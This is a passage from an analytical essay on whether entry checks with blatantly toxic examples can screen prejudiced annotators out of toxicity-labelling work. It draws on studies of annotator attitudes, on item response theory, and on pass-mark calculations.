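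An annotator who shares this attitude can call a slur toxic and oppose its removal without contradiction, since the usual definition of toxicity does not involve removal. But if the instructions mention that the labels will train a moderation tool, the annotator may reasonably see each toxic label as a vote for deletion. If they realise that the toxic label is correct and withhold it in protest, they are acting in bad faith without being hostile to anyone.

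Small changes in how a requester introduces the task might affect which annotators fail the check. Munzert and colleagues told some participants beforehand about civil liberties groups that defend free speech online. This made American participants about seven percentage points more likely to choose no action by the platform, but they found no evidence of an effect in Germany.

Free speech can also be an excuse for prejudice. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more prejudice against Black people were more inclined to invoke free speech when Black people were the target. To check for this, a requester could compare an applicant's answers about different target groups, because a principled objection to flagging should apply to all of them. This would require several items for each group.

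#### People who misread the task

When annotators fail the check because they misread the language or the instructions, the same problem would often make their other labels unreliable. The requester is then right to worry about those labels but wrong about why the annotators failed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research that traced apparent bots in online surveys to people in other countries who spoke little English and were answering for the money. Such a person might well miss an insult that is obvious to a native speaker.

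Applicants who fail because they misunderstood the instructions are easier to deal with. Balayn and Bozzon complain that toxicity datasets often leave the scale unexplained and give annotators no examples. An applicant who reads the scale backwards will fail every item, but might label well after one sentence of explanation. Explaining the expected answers and allowing another attempt would let these applicants pass, but it would also show bigoted applicants which answers to give.

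### Why the expected answer is easy to guess

People tend to give survey answers that make a good impression, which survey researchers call socially desirable answering. This is a particular problem for questions with one obviously respectable answer, such as whether the respondent voted or dislikes a minority group. As a result, surveys tend to underestimate prejudice.

The proposed check items also have an obviously respectable answer. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a systematic review, notes that society increasingly recognises that expressing prejudice in public is inappropriate. An annotator can know this without agreeing with it. People who take part in hateful online communities probably know better than most which words get a post removed.

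Applicants have a financial reason to conform, since the paid work depends on their answers, whereas ordinary survey respondents are usually paid whatever their opinions are. This may make applicants less candid, even though they answer remotely and people generally admit more on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer.

A bigoted annotator may be able to pass the check without lying. The requester asks whether a text is toxic, and the annotator can truthfully say yes while thinking that the insulted group deserves the insult, or while enjoying it because it is rude. Asking whether a text is toxic is therefore an indirect way to find out what an annotator thinks of the people it describes.

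This problem is hard to avoid because when an example is clear enough to be fair to applicants, nearly everyone can also work out which answer the requester wants.

Some bigots will still fail the check. Many applicants will not realise that a few tweets at the start of a job are a test of their attitudes, and a person who thinks an insult is simply a statement of fact may not see what is wrong with it. The check is therefore more likely to catch bigots who are unguarded or out of touch with what others find offensive than those who have thought about how to influence a dataset. A requester probably has more reason to worry about the latter group.

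People who have nothing to gain by conforming disagree even about extreme items. In the survey by Munzert and colleagues, 83% of the Americans and 87% of the Germans who saw the post "Women should be killed" rated it very or extremely hateful. The rest rated it lower on the five-point scale.

Some of these participants were probably careless, and others may have thought the post too absurd to take seriously or may avoid the top of any scale, so it would be rash to conclude that about one in six Americans is indifferent to the murder of women. A check that accepted any degree of hatefulness would have failed fewer of them. But a requester who required one of the top two ratings would have excluded 17% of the Americans over a very clear example without knowing why they answered as they did, which is a serious difficulty for the third premise.

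### Language models and remote checks

An applicant who cannot guess the expected answer can ask a language model. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) has relevant results, although it was not designed to study this. The researchers hired 124 annotators through the platform Prolific to find errors in short promotional lines about hotels written by a language model. All the annotators were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%.

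Each annotator compared ten lines with the hotels' descriptions. Two of the ten were attention checks with glaring errors, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Annotators earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed the checks. Only 24% of them passed. Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, also passed.

The 24% pass rate does not mean that three-quarters of annotators are careless. A higher share passed in an earlier exercise, where annotators only had to choose a category of error for each line and there was one attention check instead of two. After annotators who failed were removed, 19 to 22 of the 30 judgements on each line remained (roughly 63% to 73%). Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the later annotators struggled to find information in long descriptions and marked it as an error when they couldn't. Tweets are much shorter, so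 a toxicity check should have a higher pass rate.

Passing the attention check was also weak evidence of good performance on the real task. The model o3-mini passed it but marked far too few errors in the other lines. Human annotators can likewise recognise a blatant example and miss subtle ones, and adding more blatant examples would not reveal this weakness.

When screening is remote, an applicant can paste a tweet into a chatbot and copy the reply, so a correct answer may not be the applicant's own. The models that passed in 2025 are well behind the current ones, and recognising a crude slur is easier than checking a hotel description.

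Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey respondent. Over 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of data quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) argues that language models increasingly threaten the promise of "100% human" participants that platforms such as Prolific rely on. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Prolific employs one of the researchers behind the reply and two behind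 the study. The company has an interest in the answer, though that is no reason to dismiss their results.

Even if few survey respondents use chatbots, annotators may be more tempted to use one on an entry check, because a few copied answers can qualify them for many hours of paid work. A bigot who uses a model only for the check will go on to give hostile labels. One who uses it for the whole job may give acceptable labels, but they will be the model's, which defeats the purpose of asking people for their opinions.

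Supervised testing would make copying harder, but it would remove much of the speed and low cost that make crowdsourcing attractive. Supervision would also not screen out applicants who can guess the answers without help.

### Whether a pass stays valid

An entry check happens once, but annotators may work for weeks afterwards. Their labels can change in that time even if their attitudes do not, because they get tired or bored.

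*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 texts in the training batch to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. From the fifth batch onwards, two annotators produced more runs of five or more identical labels, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. This suggests that these two had begun to label with little attention, although three people are too few to say how common this is.

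In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, people who had passed the attention checks also gave poor answers later. Among those who started with an acceptable answer and then gave a poor one, nearly 60% first did so at the fourth open-ended question, which began the questions about a second previous job. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so the cause may have been the question itself rather than how long they had been working.

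What toxicity annotators read may also change them. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, argue that people who often see hate speech become less sensitive to it, and that this makes them more prejudiced against its targets. In their survey of 1,007 adults, lower sensitivity helped to explain the link between frequent exposure and prejudice. A survey alone cannot show whether the exposure or the prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may seek out places where hate speech is common.

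The experiment by Soral and colleagues is therefore more important. Participants who went through "desensitization training" with hate speech became less sensitive to it and more prejudiced than a control group. The experiment measured prejudice as social distance, meaning unwillingness to accept members of a minority in one's close environment, according to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression. Only 76 people took part.

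Later research gives this idea some support. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*. Across the eight experimental results they combined on this question, exposure made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.824, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. They did not find that exposure increased support for hateful content.

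Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, scanned the brains of thirty Polish adults. Half read hateful comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, and the other half read comments on other topics. Everyone then read stories about people in pain. A brain region associated with taking another person's perspective responded less in those who had read the hateful comments, whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab. This is consistent with reduced empathy in general, but the groups were small, and a weaker brain response does not show that someone would label toxicity differently.

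However, annotators encounter hate speech differently from ordinary social media users, because their job is to judge it. Participants in the study by Munzert and colleagues also judged posts. They rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first, which fits the desensitisation theory, but they became more likely to want posts deleted. German participants who had judged the posts were less likely to endorse an anti-Muslim statement afterwards, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Perhaps judging hate speech reminds people that others object to it. The effects were short-term, as each person saw only eight posts.

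None of these experiments followed annotators through months of paid labelling, so it is unclear whether the work makes people more prejudiced, stricter or just tired. Requesters could repeat the entry check periodically, but this would probably miss desensitisation. In a third study, a survey of 682 adolescents, Soral and colleagues found that lower sensitivity to hate speech explained the effects of exposure on prejudice, while lower sensitivity to social norms did not. An annotator who no longer minds a slur may therefore still know that others do and keep giving the expected answer.

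## How far attitudes show in toxicity labels

If the second premise is right, people who are hostile to a group should be less willing to call attacks on that group toxic. Several research teams have tested this by giving annotators attitude questionnaires as well as texts to label. Prejudice shows in the labels, sometimes strongly. But the clearest results come from texts much subtler than those a requester would use in an entry check, and some prejudiced annotators give too many toxic labels rather than too few.

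### Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran the most informative of these studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, making sure the group varied in race and politics. Each person rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any identity group.

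The task was descriptive, so participants received no definition of toxicity. They rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive anyone might find it, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the first two ratings into an offensiveness score. They measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, five statements on questions such as whether racial discrimination is still a problem in the United States and whether minorities demand too much.

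The table shows how each attitude correlated with ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A negative number means that people who scored higher on the attitude tended to find the posts less offensive or less racist.

| Attitude | Offensiveness | Racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Valuing the freedom to say offensive things | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
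| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief that there is one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |

These correlations are large for research on attitudes. Squaring them shows that racist beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings and about a quarter in offensiveness ratings. Most of the variation has other causes, but the correlations are good evidence that prejudice affects how people label.

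The attitudes overlap a great deal. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.57 with valuing the freedom to say offensive things and at 0.70 with conservative politics. This matters for the third premise, because a check that excluded people for their politics or views on free speech would exclude the wrong people.

The published correlations can be used to roughly separate racial attitudes from other views. Among people with the same score for racist beliefs, the correlation between valuing free offensive speech and ratings of the anti-Black posts shrinks to about −0.14 for offensiveness and −0.21 for racism. The correlation between conservative politics and racism ratings almost disappears, at about −0.06. Among people with the same politics, racist beliefs still correlate with racism ratings at about −0.4. Racial attitudes therefore seem to explain most of the pattern. However, some statements on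 the Modern Racism Scale are also political opinions, so no calculation can completely separate racial attitudes from politics.

The five anti-Black posts were mild for an entry check, and none contained a slur or a threat. One asked why there is no white history month, and another said that the writer does not like Black doctors but that this is "just my preference". Three research assistants had agreed that all five were offensive to minorities, so a team that relied on its own agreement would have considered them unambiguous. Yet white participants rated their offensiveness at only 3.59 out of 5 on average, and Black participants at 3.85. Rejecting everyone who found the white history month question harmless would exclude a lot of people.

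The attitudes were also milder than hatred. Someone who thinks discrimination is over may be badly mistaken but not hostile to anyone. Most participants scored low on the scale, so the correlations describe differences among ordinary people more than the behaviour of committed racists, who were probably too few to study.

For the anti-Black posts, people's own reactions correlated at 0.75 with their estimates of how offensive anyone might find the post, which weakens the argument that bigoted annotators can easily guess the expected answers. Those who saw little wrong with a post mostly doubted that others would object. Perhaps prejudice makes it harder to predict what other people find offensive, at least when a post contains no slur. But participants had no reason to conceal their opinions, and some people choose low numbers for everything.

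#### A more realistic test

Sap and colleagues then ran a second study that was closer to ordinary toxicity labelling. In it, 173 annotators gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts, 113 of which were anti-Black. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The posts could now contain slurs, and the researchers cut each attitude scale to a single question.

The associations were in the same direction but looked much weaker. Racist beliefs had a coefficient of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Valuing free offensive speech had a coefficient of −0.14 for racism, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and was not significantly associated with offensiveness.

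Prejudice may matter just as much when posts are more blatant, because any of three differences in method could make the relationship look weaker even if it had not changed. The coefficients come from a different statistical model, so they are not directly comparable with the correlations in the first study. One question also measures an attitude less precisely than five, and ratings of single posts are noisier than averages over several.

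Sap and colleagues also compared the same ratings with Perspective API's scores for the posts. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who were below average. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), and they describe the comparison as a pilot, so it is at most a hint that annotators' attitudes carry over into the software.

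### Labels that are too harsh

Prejudice can also make annotators too quick to call something toxic. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs rated harmless posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). One post was about spending imaginary money on a home studio and the last three dollars on flowers and a gift card.

The pattern was clearer in the second study, where the posts could also be vulgar. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive (coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21). The coefficient rose to 0.47 for racism ratings of posts containing a version of the n-word that Black speakers often use in a friendly way. The coefficient between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings was 0.13, just short of statistical significance.

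The annotator's own race made less difference than Sap and colleagues had expected. White and Black participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. This is one reason to measure annotators' attitudes directly rather than infer them from demographics.

A check with only toxic examples cannot catch these annotators, which is another reason to include harmless ones, some of them in the dialect.

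Selecting annotators for their liberal views does not necessarily solve the problem either. Sap and colleagues mention that some dataset makers, including Waseem (2016), did this, while others gave annotators detailed definitions. Researchers have still found bias against African American English in some of the resulting datasets.

### Sexist attitudes

Two smaller studies looked at sexism, and their results conflict.

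Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, recruited 43 annotators in the United Kingdom to relabel 1,600 texts from two existing datasets. The annotators received the relevant parts of the original guidelines and completed three short questionnaires measuring neosexism (denying that women still face discrimination and resenting their demands), social dominance (approving of inequality between groups) and right-wing authoritarianism (valuing tradition and obedience).

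People who scored high on neosexism or social dominance labeled fewer texts as sexist than people with moderate scores did. The coefficients were −1.54 for neosexism and −1.71 for social dominance, on the log-odds scale normally used for yes-or-no answers. If a moderate scorer has a 50% chance of calling a text sexist, someone high in neosexism would have about an 18% chance, and someone high in social dominance about 15%.

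High authoritarianism had the opposite effect. Its coefficient of 2.61 would raise an even chance to about 93%, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true effect could be far smaller. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism is associated with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need protection, which might make people quick to object on women's behalf. But annotators with very high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from moderate scorers, which is hard to explain if the attitude itself makes people more sensitive.

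All of these estimates are uncertain because the annotators' agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02) and some labelled many more texts than others. The annotators also leaned towards neosexism and social dominance overall, but majority voting produced 503 sexist or misogynistic labels, compared with 346 in the original datasets, so a pool of annotators with more sexist attitudes does not necessarily produce fewer sexist labels.

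*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) studied 109 annotators in the United States. The study's 140 tweets were directed at seven public figures who had agreed to take part. A legal expert and two colleagues had classed 50 as hate speech and 90 as not. Each annotator labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech".

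Hostile sexism, the attitude closest to hateful views about women, correlated only weakly with the labels. The correlation was −0.17 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the experts, and 0.13 with the share of tweets that an annotator called hate speech. If anything, the more hostile annotators labeled slightly more tweets as hate speech, the opposite of what the second premise implies.

Benevolent sexism had a much stronger connection, correlating at 0.48 with the share of hate labels and at −0.47 with accuracy. The experts judged nearly two-thirds of the tweets not hateful, so annotators who gave more hate labels were likely to be less accurate. Also contrary to expectation, right-leaning annotators called 41.5% of tweets hate speech in the first task, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning annotators.

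Carelessness could explain part of this. Five of the six options in the second task were kinds of hate speech, so an annotator clicking at random would have labelled about 83% of the tweets as hateful. Random answers to a questionnaire also produce middling scores, which are relatively high for any attitude that most people reject. Hettiachchi and colleagues removed nine people who failed attention checks, but such checks do not catch every careless annotator.

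The two studies had only 43 and 109 annotators, too few for either to settle how sexism affects labels. But together they show that a requester cannot assume prejudice always leads to too few toxic labels.

### Opinions and instructions

People also have opinions about the subject of a text, apart from any prejudice against a group. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed a simple test of how these opinions affect labels in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Annotators would label statements about ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as biased or neutral. Each topic would have four statements, two on each side. Annotators would give their own opinion on each topic only afterwards.

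Hube and colleagues expected people to see statements they agreed with as neutral. They presented the design without results, but Hettiachchi and colleagues report that later work by the same team found that annotators with strong opinions, even experienced ones, produced biased labels. The task was not toxicity labelling, but its design is useful because statements on both sides of a topic make it possible to distinguish a biased annotator from one who is merely strict.

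Instructions can reduce the influence of annotators' opinions, especially when annotators must follow the instructions to get paid. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine Mechanical Turk annotators, all of whom worked mainly for the money. Most put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views. One considered the idea of hate speech a thinly disguised attempt at censorship, but still followed instructions to get paid. Another admitted to sometimes putting personal values first and getting into trouble for it.

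A short definition may not be enough to make annotators agree, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* cites an experiment in which people who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partly towards it, but their agreement remained low, with an alpha of 0.29.

### What a blatant example can measure

The studies above found that racist beliefs affected ratings most on posts that ordinary people disagree about. Nearly everyone gives the same answer to a blatant example, so there are few differences for attitudes to explain.

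If 98% of annotators call an item toxic, the correlation between prejudice and the answer can be no higher than about 0.35, even if the 2% who disagree are the most prejudiced people in the group. For an item that divides annotators evenly, the limit is about 0.80. Both limits assume that prejudice is normally distributed.

Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with test questions, gives a more exact account. A common version describes the chance that a particular annotator calls a particular item toxic as

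P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where:

- P is the chance of a toxic label.
- θ (theta) is the annotator's readiness to call texts toxic. An average annotator has a θ of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation.
- b is the item's threshold, the readiness at which an annotator has an even chance of calling it toxic. Blatant items have very low thresholds.
- a is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance rises as readiness increases.

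An item is useful for measuring readiness if people with slightly different values of θ tend to answer it differently. The standard measure of this is information, which in this model equals a²P(1 − P) and is highest when P is 0.5. A borderline item that splits ordinary annotators evenly has information of 0.25a², while a blatant item that they call toxic 98% of the time has 0.0196a². It therefore takes about 13 blatant items to provide as much information about differences between ordinary annotators as one borderline item.

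The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate of θ is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. With a set at 1.5 for illustration, ten blatant items would measure an ordinary annotator's readiness with a standard error of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is far too imprecise to show whether the annotator is stricter or more lenient than average. Ten borderline items would reduce the standard error to about 0.4.

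Blatant items can still be useful, because the information they provide depends on who is answering. The table uses the same value of a and shows P(1 − P), which must be multiplied by a² to give the information.

| Annotator's readiness (θ) | Chance of calling the blatant item toxic | P(1 − P), blatant item | Chance of calling the borderline item toxic | P(1 − P), borderline item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
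| 0 (average) | 98% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.250 |
| −1 | 92% | 0.077 | 18% | 0.149 |
| −2 | 71% | 0.206 | 5% | 0.045 |
| −3 | 35% | 0.228 | 1% | 0.011 |

An annotator three standard deviations below average almost never calls the borderline item toxic, but neither do most annotators who are two below. The blatant item separates them much better, since the chance of calling it toxic is 35% at three standard deviations below average and 71% at two. At this extreme, the blatant item carries about 21 times as much information as the borderline one. Blatant items therefore suit the proposed check, which is meant to pick out a few very unusual annotators.

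A very low readiness to call texts toxic does not necessarily indicate hatred, because the model would give a bigot the same low θ as someone who has the scale backwards.

Giving each person a single θ is also a simplification, because the annotators in the studies by Sap and colleagues who were lenient about anti-Black posts tended to be harsher about African American English. Finally, the model assumes that applicants are as candid in the check as in the paid task, so anyone who guesses the expected answers will appear to have a higher θ than they do.

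#### From a correlation to a failed item

The same reasoning shows what a correlation of the size Sap and colleagues found might mean for a screening check. Suppose that racist beliefs and readiness to call anti-Black posts toxic are both normally distributed and correlate at −0.5, and that the 2% of annotators with the lowest readiness miss a blatant item.

Under these assumptions, the most prejudiced 5% of annotators would miss the item about 12% of the time, six times the average rate, so a miss would be evidence of prejudice. But about 88% of this group would still answer as expected, and about 69% of the misses would come from people outside the group.

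These figures are illustrative, and the check could work better or worse in practice. The correlation is probably lower for a single post than for the average of five, and accidental errors and dishonest answers would weaken it further. But openly hateful people may differ from everyone else by more than a correlation among mostly moderate people suggests, in which case they would get the item wrong more often.

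### Measuring how strict annotators are

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses a model of this kind. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 annotators in the United States to label them. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, rather than only whether it was hateful. Some questions were about mild features such as disrespect, and others were about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

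Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, explain how the model turns these answers into scores. For each question, it compares the chance that an annotator chooses a rating with the chance that they choose the rating just below it:

log(chance of the higher rating / chance of the lower rating) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − difficulty of that rating

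A question is difficult if comments rarely have the feature it asks about, so the question about genocide should be more difficult than the one about disrespect. Severity is a slightly confusing name, because an annotator with high severity has a high threshold for hatefulness and so gives fewer hateful ratings. Each extra unit of severity divides an annotator's odds of choosing the higher rating by about 2.7. The model treats all questions as equally discriminating, so it has no equivalent of a.

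Kennedy and colleagues estimated annotators' severity with a reliability of 94%, which means that nearly all the variation in their estimates reflected real differences between annotators rather than measurement error. They had far more data than an entry check provides. Each annotator gave 260 answers, ten about each of 26 comments that ranged from supportive to genocidal. The median annotator took 49 minutes and earned $7, which would be a lot of time and money to spend on each applicant before they start work.

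Six of the 26 comments came from a reference set of 70 that the researchers had chosen to represent seven levels of hatefulness, ten for each level. The reference comments resembled check items in this respect, but they covered the whole range instead of only the plainly toxic end. Because many annotators rated the same reference comments, the model could compare annotators who otherwise rated different comments.

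The model also helps distinguish strict annotators from careless ones. An annotator who consistently rates comments as less hateful than others do has a high severity, which the model can allow for when it scores the comments. An annotator whose ratings are erratic fits the model poorly. Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators do not need to agree as long as each is consistent, and that agreement can be misleading because several people may share the same bias.

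The project was built to preserve different perspectives, but Sachdeva and colleagues report that the team still removed annotators with extreme severity. The team also removed those whose answers were too random or too uniform, who finished too quickly, or who failed to identify the groups that comments targeted. These and a few technical criteria reduced the number of annotators from 11,143 to 8,472, a loss of 24%.

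Severity does not measure prejudice. Annotators answered demographic questions but did not complete a prejudice scale, so a high severity score could reflect hostility, tolerance of rude language or a narrow idea of what counts as hate. A single score can also hide prejudice against one group. The corpus records which groups each comment targets, so researchers could look for such prejudice, but with 26 comments per annotator, few would target any one group.

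### Clear items or revealing ones

A requester can learn more about most annotators' attitudes from borderline items than from blatant ones, because almost everyone gives the agreed answer to blatant items. But borderline items have no agreed answer, so it is hard to justify marking anyone wrong on them.

Racist beliefs probably influence how people rate the white history month post, so their ratings can reveal their attitudes. But an annotator who finds the post tiresome rather than toxic has given a defensible answer, and rejecting them over one such post would be a political test.

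One way around this problem is to judge annotators by their overall pattern of labels instead of by right answers, as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus does. The requester can then use borderline items without deciding the correct label for each. Annotators still disagree, however, and the requester must still choose how severe or lenient they may be, because the model cannot determine where leniency becomes unacceptable.

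A requester could also compare answers about different groups, for example with applicants who object to flagging. The check could include the remark about not liking Black doctors, and later the same remark about white doctors. Someone who calls only the remark about white doctors toxic is applying a double standard, whatever the right answers are. This is closer to prejudice than general leniency is. But applicants may notice the pairs, and a difference between the two answers is not always a sign of hostility, because some people sincerely believe that a remark is worse when its target has a history of being excluded.

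None of the studies described here screened annotators with plainly toxic examples and compared the results with the annotators' measured attitudes. They support a weaker form of the second premise, that prejudice affects labels on texts whose toxicity is debatable, but they don't show how often prejudiced people mislabel plainly toxic ones.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give a large group the check, then subtler texts to label, and finally an attitude questionnaire, the order that Hube and colleagues proposed. The group would have to be large because an item that 98% of people answer as expected produces only 20 misses among 1,000 annotators. Half of the participants should believe that further paid work depends on passing the check. If prejudiced participants failed less often in that half, the difference would show how many of them can give the expected answer when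 they have a reason to.

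## Setting the pass mark

The third premise is that few people without hateful views fail to call the check items toxic. How many people fail the screening depends on the pass mark as well as the items. A requester who allows one wrong answer will turn away far fewer people than one who allows none, but will also let in more of the people the screening is meant to keep out.

Applicants with hateful views are probably a small minority, so even if only a small share of the other applicants fail, most of those rejected may simply have made a mistake.

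### Pass marks in practice

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 69 of them, around half, gave no clear account of their quality control. Only twelve tested their annotators, even counting attention checks as tests.

The closest real relative of the proposed check is probably the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a language model trained on human judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. They hired about 40 contractors, using four criteria:

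1. How often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive.
2. How often the candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of several model answers.
3. How well the candidate answered sensitive prompts, on a scale from one to seven.
4. Which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on sensitive texts, 75% agreement on rankings and an average score of six for the written answers. The self-assessment had no cutoff. OpenAI included it because the law prevented it from hiring contractors by demographic group. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymised results.

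"Sensitive" covered anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent and political text. A candidate could therefore lose marks for not flagging a political remark, and a bigot who knew that slurs upset people could do well. Candidates who flag very little can also get a high percentage. If only a quarter of the texts were sensitive, flagging none of them would score 75%.

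The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for separate annotators hired from the same suppliers without the test. This is only weak evidence against the test, because Ouyang and colleagues did not design it to raise agreement, and a team chosen to cover many groups may well disagree more.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta gave prospective annotators for its Llama 2 language models. One covered grammar, reading and writing. Another had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In a third, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. In the last, they wrote their own answers. A candidate could fail because of poor grammar or because their preferences differed from the team's.

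Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020), in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, wanted annotators to find malevolent replies in Twitter conversations, to help develop chatbots that avoid them. Applicants took a 12-question test with a pass mark of 90 out of 100, which allows one mistake if the questions carry equal weight. The researchers designed it to show whether applicants could separate malevolent replies from harmless ones, use the context, recognise implicit malevolence and tell the categories apart.

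Eight of the 12 questions asked applicants to choose the right pair of categories for two replies. In one, an order to listen was "dominance" and a remark that plagiarism is no big deal was "deceit". Only one question was plainly about agreeing with prejudice. In that question, one person makes a hateful generalisation about a group, another replies "I agree", and the applicant has to label the reply. An applicant could see nothing wrong with that reply and still pass.

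The table compares these tests with three from earlier sections.

| Test | Wrong answers allowed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, sensitive texts | About a quarter | Finding people who notice harmful text |
| *Llama 2*, grading and ranking | 4 of 31 | Agreement with Meta's quality criteria |
| Zhang, Ren and de Rijke | 1 of 12 | Applying a set of categories |
| *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* | 12 of 50 | Understanding toxicity and its subtypes |
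| Dorner and colleagues | 1 of 10 | Excluding bots, malicious annotators and people who misunderstood the task |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 3 of 10 | Data quality in general |

A requester who borrows a pass mark of 75% or 90% from these projects is using a number chosen for a different purpose. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, for example, an applicant could mislabel every identity attack and still reach 75% if the test contained no more than 12 of them. The recruiting company then took the highest scorers, so the actual pass mark was probably higher than 75% and depended on who else applied.

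The same percentage is also much stricter in a short test. With only three attention checks, as in Hakimi and colleagues' qualification round, an 80% threshold allows no misses. If careful annotators get each check right 95% of the time, about one in seven will fail.

Pass rates on qualification tests vary widely, and they don't indicate whether the right people failed. For *WANLI* (2022), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 69 of the 300 people who took the test passed. Wulczyn and colleagues' test removed roughly 2% of annotators. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment during an uprising in Bangladesh, all 14 annotators passed the qualification round.

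### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them hold hateful views that affect their labels. The check has five blatantly toxic items. Each of the 50 calls any given item toxic with probability 0.8, and each of the other 950 does so with probability 0.98. A person's answers are independent. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If a person gives the expected answer to each item with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k expected answers out of n:

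C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Under a five-of-five rule, which allows no misses, the calculation is short:

- A person with hateful views passes with probability 0.8^5 = 0.328 and fails with probability 0.672. About 34 of the 50 fail.
- Anyone else passes with probability 0.98^5 = 0.904 and fails with probability 0.096. About 91 of the 950 fail.

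Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that someone who failed holds hateful views:

(0.672 × 0.05) / (0.672 × 0.05 + 0.096 × 0.95) = 0.27

So 73% of the exclusions are wrongful. The check still reduces the share of people with hateful views, as the requester wanted, from 5% to 1.9%, or about 16 of the 875 people admitted.

Under a four-of-five rule, which allows one miss, the chance of passing also includes the chance of exactly four expected answers:

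- A person with hateful views passes with probability 0.8^5 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 = 0.737. About 13 of the 50 fail.
- Anyone else passes with probability 0.98^5 + 5 × 0.98^4 × 0.02 = 0.996. About 4 of the 950 fail.

Now 78% of the exclusions are correct, but the share of admitted annotators with hateful views falls only to 3.7%.

The five-of-five rule wrongly excludes 91 people, most of whom missed only one item. Allowing one miss would pass nearly all of them, but it would also pass about 20 of the 50 people with hateful views, because those 20 also missed only one.

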